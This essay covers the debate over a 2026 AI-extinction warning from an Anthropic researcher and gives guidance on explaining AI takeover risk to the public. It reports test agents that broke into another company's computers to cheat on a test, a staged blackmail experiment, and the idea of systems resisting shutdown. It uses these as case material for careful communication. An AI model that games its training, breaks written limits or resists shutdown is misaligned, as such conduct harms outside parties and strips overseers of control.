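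The thread made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they held this fear themselves, and Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", but they could not establish how common the fear was. The second claim was that the danger is real, and their word is much weaker evidence for that. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* admitted that nobody could check such vague warnings, but argued that ignoring people who see unreleased models would be reckless. Seeing those models gives insiders better knowledge of what AI can do, but no special knowledge of whether governments and other companies could contain it.

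Forlini complained mainly that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. A friend who covers arts and culture had asked her about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", and she found no answer in the thread. Coxon appealed most directly to laboratory researchers, urging them to call for different conditions.

But Coxon did mention remedies in later posts. According to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he described the Hugging Face attack as a warning that made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree to slow down. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reported that he also wrote that preventing a global race might eventually take extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. So Forlini was right that he had given ordinary readers nothing to do, but wrong if she meant that he had proposed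 nothing. She also thought his vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything.

### The marketing charge

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Critics said that warnings of extinction advertised the power of its products and invited rules that only the biggest companies could afford to follow. Suspicion of the company's motives predated Coxon's thread. When Anthropic called in June for a way to slow AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

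Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Employees had to stay six months before they owned their shares, and he had left after four. This is a good answer to the charge that he was promoting Anthropic's shares. But he still held equity in OpenAI, so it does not rule out every financial motive, and it does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic.

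What Hubinger wrote is better evidence against a marketing plan. A company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan for controlling its future product. The warning also gave opponents a reason to obstruct the offering. David Sacks, chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that the offering must wait until someone had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate.

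Azeem Azhar, who invests in AI and writes about it, proposed a test in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk should appear in the prospectus it filed before selling shares. The test would catch a company that told the public one thing and investors another. But passing it would prove little, because lawyers have good reason to list even remote dangers to protect the company from lawsuits.

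Nathan Lambert thought Coxon was acting in good faith, although his remark in Interconnects that "fear sells" can sound like the same accusation. He meant that people can't look away from frightening stories. He did see some coordination, since Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, and he suspected that Coxon had also asked advocacy groups to spread the posts. He called this normal practice and thought nobody had expected the result. Pirate Wires later claimed, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had denied working with outside organisations. The claim appears in SmokingJoe's forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026). The evidence for it is weak, and who booked the interviews has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

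Lambert himself argued that laboratory staff may be sincere but wrong. He thought a "religious energy" at the leading companies, above all Anthropic, distorted how people there saw technical progress. He acknowledged that many of them had repeatedly been right about AI's progress, but did not think this made their next forecast right. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thought disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure deserved debate. He feared that the episode would leave little room for people who held both views, because enthusiasts for faster AI could now dismiss all safety work as part of a panic.

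### Reckless by their own account

In Newport's view, employees of an American company had said in public that they were building something they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, and had then shown no interest in stopping. He argued that if they believed this, their conduct was reckless even if Hubinger's estimate was wrong and there was no danger. He suggested that a belief in salvation through technology drove them, and he approved of the AI researcher Gary Marcus's call for people to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

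Newport exaggerated insiders' lack of interest in slowing down. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, wanted the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Many insiders were evidently interested in slowing down, but only if the companies did so together.

Their defence is that if a company stops alone, someone less careful will take the lead. This works only if the company's presence lowers the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. If it would be 12% without Anthropic, because a careless rival would take its place, staying makes everyone safer. If it would be 8%, because Anthropic's competition makes every company hurry, staying makes everyone less safe. Hubinger's estimate would be 10% in both cases, so quoting it cannot settle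 whether Anthropic should continue. The company would have to show that it slows or improves the race, and its belief in its own good intentions is weak evidence of that.

### How officials answered

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He described the thread as all the fears about AI gathered into one well-written tweet, and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. He said little about whether Coxon was wrong. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time over safeguards on military use of its models, and Michael said it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

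Franzen (2026) says in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also shrugged off the concern. He links to a Guardian report of 16 September that Vice President J.D. Vance had dismissed AI regulation. Someone can dismiss regulation without denying the danger, because they may think the risk is serious and still expect rules to make things worse. Franzen agreed with Trump about extinction, but for his own reason. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives grounds to doubt this.

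Other politicians took the warning seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, who had opposed AI regulation for fear of falling behind China, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and arranged a briefing for senators. Representative Lori Trahan used the occasion to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to create oversight of advanced models. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune (2026).

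Beijing publicly rejected Amodei's call to curb China's AI development, an early setback for the third step of his plan.

### The November statement

Investors were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares ten weeks after one of its researchers had put the chance of human extinction above 10%. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest such offering ever.

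The day before, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center presented the signatories as a rare coalition. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

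Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's charges that Anthropic described recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first charge bears on the marketing dispute more directly than Azhar's test does, because a company that presents self-improvement as a strength is telling investors what it means to do, while listing it as a danger may only be self-protection.

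Like the 2023 statement, this one attracted signers who disagree about the size of the risk. They include Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is nearly certain if companies build superintelligence; Marcus, who had said in September that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They could all sign because the statement is about one company's honesty and conduct. The signatures are therefore not evidence that a thousand people expect a takeover.

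The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles Anthropic out because of how the company presents itself. That is a fair reason to hold it to what it says. Singling it out may also teach other companies that the safest course is to warn the public less. By late November, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, which could also penalise companies that kept quiet.

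### How much was the wording, and how much the timing?

People had resigned from AI companies with warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared their audiences:

| Resignation | Words that people quoted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
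| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and concludes that the timing was right. The posts were less similar than that, because Leike criticised his employer's priorities, while Coxon wrote about everyone dying and gave a date. Hubinger, a serving head of alignment, also agreed with Coxon within hours and added a number, and neither of the others had such support. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from the effects of wording and Hubinger's support.

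There is independent evidence that timing mattered, though. In August, before Coxon had written anything, Engagious' focus groups took such warnings more seriously after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face. Opposition to data centres had become the majority view in February and March, so many people already had a grievance against the industry. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, and *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular podcast, released an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

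Chance and imitation may explain the rest of the difference in attention between Coxon's warning and Sharma's. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

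Most of the policy response also had earlier origins. Trahan had already introduced her bill, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slower pace two days before the thread. Amodei had signed the July letter, and both reasons he gave in his essay were developments from that summer. The essay did come just days after the resignation, as the New York Times noted in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Coxon may have led him to publish sooner and probably brought the essay more readers, but probably didn't change his mind.

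The wording more clearly affected what people argued about. Coxon's general accusations led journalists to ask for documents. Hubinger's "10%" shifted the dispute from company conduct to the odds of extinction, and Newport based his charge of recklessness on Hubinger's admission that there was no plan. A post about only the Hugging Face attack might have reached fewer people, but critics could have argued about the transcripts.

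## Writing and checking an account for non-specialists

Coxon and Hubinger reached millions of people in September, but readers had to argue about what the two were predicting, what evidence they had and what anyone should do. A writer with more time can settle those points before publishing. The seven steps below begin with the claim, because a vague claim makes every later step harder.

### 1. Fix the claim and the time span

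A narrow claim, such as "AI systems will take lasting power against people's will by 2070", is better for an explanation than a broad one, such as "AI could be catastrophic". More people will agree with the broad claim, and events are less likely to disprove it, but it covers everything from a banking collapse to human extinction, so nobody can say what would count as evidence for it. The narrow claim should fit in one sentence that names an event, a cause and a date.

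The usual mistake is to change the claim halfway through. An article might open by discussing AI takeover, quote someone's estimate of the probability of extinction, and end with a warning about the next two years. Readers will then take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

### 2. Separate events from forecasts

It helps to mark each sentence in a draft as describing either something that has happened or something that somebody expects. For a general audience, the event should usually come first, because readers can check it. Engagious found that its most persuasive script moved from present problems to the Hugging Face attack, and only then to future risks. Opening with the forecast would show sooner why the subject matters, so the forecast should follow soon after the event.

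A common error is to state a takeover forecast as confidently as an event that has already happened, as in "AI has already begun to break free". The opposite error is to argue that a takeover can't happen because it never has.

### 3. Choose one documented example

One well-told case usually works better than a list. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances.

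A staged test, such as the blackmail experiment, is easy to describe, but readers will ask whether the researchers set it up to get that result. A real incident isn't open to this objection but takes longer to explain. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best choice at present because outside investigators had access to the transcripts.

People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of a case, so a vivid example can make a harm seem more common than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using this tendency to make AI a bigger political issue, however common the harm is. Someone explaining the risk should correct for it instead. In the July case, that means adding that OpenAI had removed several safeguards, and that its scan of tens of millions of ordinary coding records found no high-severity incidents.

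### 4. Explain the mechanism in ordinary words

It is often best to describe what people did and what the system then did, as in "The company rewarded the system for finishing tasks, and it learned to finish them by cheating." Technical terms such as "reward misspecification" are precise, but most readers won't understand them. Human terms such as "wants" and "lies" are quick to understand but suggest feelings and malice, which the argument doesn't depend on. A writer who uses "wants" can explain in one sentence that it is shorthand for what the system's behaviour is directed at.

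Writers' most common mistake is leaving out the middle of the argument, as in the story of the hospital chain's agent. A reader should be able to explain afterwards why a system with a harmless task might resist being switched off, and why people might fail to stop it.

### 5. State the strongest objection

Answering only an easy objection, such as "AI is only autocomplete", keeps an article short and persuasive, but informed readers will notice that stronger objections are missing. A much stronger one is that people and other AI systems would stop a rogue system long before it gained lasting power, as people stopped the July agents. A good way to check the paragraph is to show it to someone who holds that view and ask whether they recognise it as their own.

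The objection belongs before the probability, so that readers can take it into account when they see the number.

### 6. Give a probability with its source and spread

Leaving out a probability avoids false precision, but readers will then supply their own. According to *What Is My Cancer Risk*, which examined online risk calculators, the word "small" can mean 2% to some people and 10% to others. A single number is easy to remember but hides how much experts disagree. Naming its source and indicating the range of expert estimates takes only one more sentence.

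Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 1,122 people, who read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague wording. Only the vague wording made a statistically significant difference.

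Larger studies mostly agree. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found among 10,519 people that giving a range with a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the statistic but not in its source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, although most used fictitious settings.

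The experiments by van der Bles and Kerr concern facts about the present or past that someone could in principle check. A takeover estimate is about the future, and experts disagree about it. The disagreement seems to matter more to readers. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments and found that most of the negative effects came from uncertainty presented as disagreement among experts. However, in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that disagreement made attitudes only slightly less favourable and did not damage credibility.

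A writer should report the disagreement anyway, since it is a good reason for readers to be less sure. Admitting uncertainty early can also limit the loss of trust if a claim later turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. They lost less trust in the representative if the first message had admitted uncertainty.

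The format of a number also affects how well people understand it. Researchers who study health risks often recommend natural frequencies, which count cases instead of giving percentages. For example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 people have a disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. Then 103 people test positive, and 8 of them are ill. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems when they saw natural frequencies, compared with 4% when they saw probabilities.

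That advantage mostly disappears for a takeover estimate, which is a single probability with no test result to combine it with. Even in medicine, the randomised trial *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* concluded that natural frequencies are not an all-purpose solution. Natural frequencies also require a group to count. *Beyond Fracture Probability* recommends the form "X out of 100 people like you", but we don't have 100 planets like ours to count. The phrase "in 5 out of 100 possible futures" would wrongly suggest that the figure came from a count.

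Percentages are therefore better for the risk itself. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that percentages were the clearest format but made a risk seem lowest, while "1 in x" made it seem highest. A writer who switches from "5%" to "1 in 20" halfway through an article may alarm readers without telling them anything new. Frequencies work well for showing how opinion is spread among researchers, because researchers can be counted. In the 2023 survey, for example, about 38 of every 100 researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

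Writers often mistakenly say that 5% of researchers expect extinction, when the median researcher gave it a 5% chance. They also often leave out the date, though *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, recommends giving a time interval with every risk.

### 7. Say what can be done, and by whom

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger in order to make people act. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. They measured the effect as

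d = (average with the fear appeal − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. Overall, d was 0.29, so the average person who received a fear appeal was closer to the recommended attitude or behaviour than about 61% of those who did not. d was 0.43 when the message also included a statement that the recommended action works or that people can take it, and 0.21 when it did not.

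*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) distinguishes between telling people that an action works and telling them that they are able to take it. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals were more effective when they included information that the action works. Telling people that they are able to take it made no clear difference, although only one study had varied that information by itself.

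In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in action between moderate and high levels of fear. They also tested several predictions from terror management theory, which concerns how people defend themselves against reminders of death, and found no support for them. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on this theory to explain why messages about extinction fail, so that part of their explanation is doubtful.

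No personal precaution against AI takeover is comparable to getting a vaccine. A writer can suggest something for readers to do, which makes them feel less helpless, or describe what should be done by governments and companies, which hold most of the power. It is usually best to connect the two, for example by suggesting that readers ask their representative to support mandatory incident reports. Fear appeals worked better for one-time actions (d = 0.43) than for repeated ones (d = 0.21), so one specific request is probably better than a general call to stay involved.

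The usual mistake is to promise too much. Nobody can show that a particular law would prevent a takeover. A writer can accurately say that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made attacks by its current agents much rarer, and that a law could require such safeguards.

### How far results from health messages carry over

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Someone who fears tetanus can get a vaccine that doctors know works, and it protects that person directly. But an AI takeover has never happened, no remedy has a record of preventing one, and one person's action hardly changes the risk.

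Climate change shares some of these features. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect size (d) of only 0.06 for environmental messages, compared with 0.31 overall. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, so how much weaker the effect is remains uncertain.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12%, more than any other approach. But it lowered support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change, and it seemed to reduce the number who would do a tedious task to get trees planted. The time people had already spent on the message may explain part of that reduction. A later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological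 distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, found some evidence that a similar message made people more willing to exert effort.

Even health research has more evidence on attitudes than on action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study fear made no difference.

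The results on clarity should carry over best to writing about AI. Someone who misunderstands "small" in a leaflet about cancer will probably misunderstand it in an article about AI. The results on action are a much weaker guide, and the climate test suggests that the message people share most may not be the one that gets them to act.

### One explanation in three versions

Each version below has 120 words and covers the same ground.

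**Alarmist**

| Text | Comment |
|---|---|
| In July 2026, rogue AIs escaped from OpenAI and went on a hacking rampage. | Leaves out the aim, which was to pass a test |
| And nobody knew how to stop them. | False; Hugging Face locked them out |
| These machines lie, cheat and want power, because that is what intelligence does. | The agents did cheat, but intelligence alone does not imply a wish for power |
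| Soon they will be smarter than all of us, and then they will take over and kill everyone. | States a forecast as fact, gives no date, and treats takeover and extinction as one event |
| The only people who deny this work for the AI companies. | False, and replaces the objection with an insult |
| Even the scientists who build AI admit there is a 10% chance that it will wipe out humanity. | Turns some people's estimates into a consensus, and a guess into a confession |
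| Would you put your children on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing? | Suggests that someone has measured the risk |
| We have perhaps two years left, and no government on Earth is doing anything to stop it. | The date has no source, and some governments already test AI models |
| It may already be too late. | Gives readers a reason to do nothing |

**Dismissive**

| Text | Comment |
|---|---|
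| In July 2026, a software glitch at OpenAI let some test programs look at another company's files. | Hides the fact that agents broke in and knew the target was off limits |
| The company fixed it within days, and nobody got hurt. | Fair about Hugging Face, but OpenAI took longer to realise that its agents were responsible |
| AI is only autocomplete, so it cannot want anything or plan anything. | The agents carried out joint plans for days, whatever one calls their motives |
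| The idea that it could take over comes from Hollywood films. | The source of an idea does not show whether it is true |
| A few excitable researchers believe it, but they have been predicting doom for years. | Describes the people and ignores their argument |
| Most experts put the chance at practically zero, and numbers like these are guesses anyway. | The survey median was 5%; if the numbers are guesses, so is "practically zero" |
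| If a system ever did misbehave, somebody would simply switch it off. | Assumes that people would notice in time and could manage without it |
| The companies know what they are doing, and new rules would only hand the future to China. | Competition with China is a serious concern, but this states one possible result as certain |
| There are real problems to worry about, and this is not one. | Assumes what the writer needed to show |

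**Calibrated**

| Text | Comment |
|---|---|
| In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers to cheat on the test. | An event, with its date and the agents' aim |
| Within days, that company had locked them out. | The reassuring part of the same event |
| Training rewards results, so it can teach AI to break rules that get in the way. | The mechanism in ordinary words, with "can" instead of "will" |
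| Some researchers fear that far more capable systems could take power from people permanently. | Clearly a forecast, and about takeover, not extinction |
| Others expect people to stop such systems, as happened in July. | A strong objection, with evidence |
| In 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of power within 100 years. | Gives the source, event and time span; the event is broader than a rogue takeover because it includes misuse |
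| Their middle answer was 5%, but some answers were far higher. | One number and a sign of the spread |
| In OpenAI's own tests, its usual safeguards made such attacks far rarer, and governments could make safeguards mandatory. | An action, who could take it, and evidence that it works on present systems |

The calibrated version still has a weakness. The safeguards worked on current agents, which is limited evidence that they would work on the far more capable systems in the fourth sentence. A writer with room for another 20 words should say so.

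### The same account for three audiences

A legislator needs to know what a decision would achieve. Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules properly. It therefore helps to name both the measure and the agency responsible. For an imaginary bill, a speaker might say:

> In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took nine days to notice. No assessment has found that today's systems could seize lasting power. Some researchers think later ones could, and in 2023 their middle estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent within a century. This bill would make companies report break-ins to the Department of Energy within a week. Reporting would also help against ordinary hacking,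 so you can support the bill without sharing the larger worry.

A sceptical engineer will want the test conditions and the limits of the inference:

> OpenAI gave its agents 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and removed some of the usual safeguards. About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company, mostly to learn how the scoring worked. This shows that training agents to get results can lead them to break written limits, but not that they had any aim beyond the task. What result would persuade you that they had one?

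An anxious teenager needs an honest answer that doesn't leave them alone with the danger. In a trial of short climate videos, *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, the most common word that came to mind afterwards was "hope" among those who saw a positive video and "death" among those who saw a negative one. The positive videos also brought more words about action to mind, without necessarily reducing words about danger. A hopeful account therefore doesn't have to deny the risk:

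> Some scientists worry that AI could one day get out of people's control. Most AI researchers in a big survey thought a disaster like that probably wouldn't happen, and the AI we have now doesn't seem able to do it. When AI agents broke into a company last summer, people locked them out. Other people are working on better tests and stronger rules. You can learn how AI works, or ask a politician what they're doing about it, but you don't have to think about it every day. If it keeps you awake, it may help to talk to someone you trust.

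### Short answers to common questions

*Can't we just unplug it?* "Usually, yes, and people did stop the agents in July. It would be harder if nobody noticed the problem, if copies were running elsewhere, or if hospitals and banks could no longer work without the system. So we should make sure we can still switch these systems off, and practise doing it." Beginning the answer with "no" would be wrong about present systems.

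*Isn't this science fiction?* "A takeover has only ever happened in fiction, but the July break-in was real. Researchers worry about capable systems that pursue a goal in ways we have forbidden and that we can't correct, not about machines that hate us." When Engagious' script acknowledged the resemblance to Hollywood, participants began naming films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*, which gave them a familiar comparison. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that films can also make the subject seem to belong with supervillains, so it is best to acknowledge the resemblance once and return to the real case.

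*If it's so dangerous, why do they keep building it?* "Some of them don't think it is that dangerous. Others say that if they stopped alone, a less careful company would take the lead. They also expect great benefits, and there is a lot of money in it. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the American government to help make a joint slowdown possible." This answer gives their reasons without endorsing them, so a listener may still decide that they ought to stop.

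*Should I be afraid?* "I think the risk is real, though a takeover probably won't happen. It deserves serious work from governments and companies, but you don't need to be on guard against it at home. If you'd like to help, you could ask your representative whether they support independent testing." This answer is honest only if the person giving it believes that the risk is real and that a takeover is unlikely.

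### What the usual analogies get right and wrong

Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, yet people invented contraception. This illustrates well how a process that selects for one result can produce creatures that pursue another. But evolution has no foresight, whereas AI developers choose the training data, test the model and can retrain it. The mismatch is also only partial, since many people love their children and want to have them. The analogy shows that AI training can go wrong, but not how often or how badly.

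Comparing AI to nuclear weapons helps explain the politics. Rival countries may all be safer if they accept limits, but each is afraid to go first, and inspections can help. The comparison is misleading about the danger, because a bomb does not make plans, as a rogue AI could, and governments knew what a bomb would do before they agreed to control it. Weapons are also much easier to separate from civilian life than software that millions of people use at work. The word "nuclear" recalls Hiroshima, so it may make readers more afraid than the evidence on AI justifies.

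**Aircraft safety** is the best analogy for explaining independent testing and incident reports, since passengers don't rely on the manufacturer's word alone. It is a poor way to explain a probability, as the Boeing comparison showed. It also leaves out a major disagreement about whether people could learn from a failure. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but pessimists such as Soares think the first serious failure of superintelligence might leave nobody to investigate it.

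A writer should use an analogy to make one point and say where the comparison no longer holds. If the argument fails without the analogy, the writer was using the analogy in place of evidence.

### A checklist for someone else's article or talk

1. **Claim.** Can you write down what it predicts, with an event, a cause and a date? If not, the number and the evidence will be hard to judge.
2. **Events and forecasts.** Underline everything that has already happened. Is what remains clearly a forecast?
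3. **Main example.** Does it explain what people told the AI system to do, which safeguards were off, and who checked the account?
4. **Mechanism.** Is there a reason for each step from a capable system to lasting control, including why people fail to stop it?
5. **Objection.** Would an informed opponent recognise their own view?
6. **Number.** Whose estimate is it, of what event, by when, and how widely do others differ?
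7. **Wording.** Does the headline make the same claim as the text? Would the argument survive without words such as "escaped" or "hysteria"?
8. **Remedy.** Who is supposed to act, would the action address this particular danger, and is there any evidence that it works?
9. **Interests.** What does the speaker gain if you believe this? The answer is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but does not show that the claim is false.
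10. **Sources.** Look up one alarming statement and one reassuring statement where they first appeared. Did the original have conditions that the article left out?
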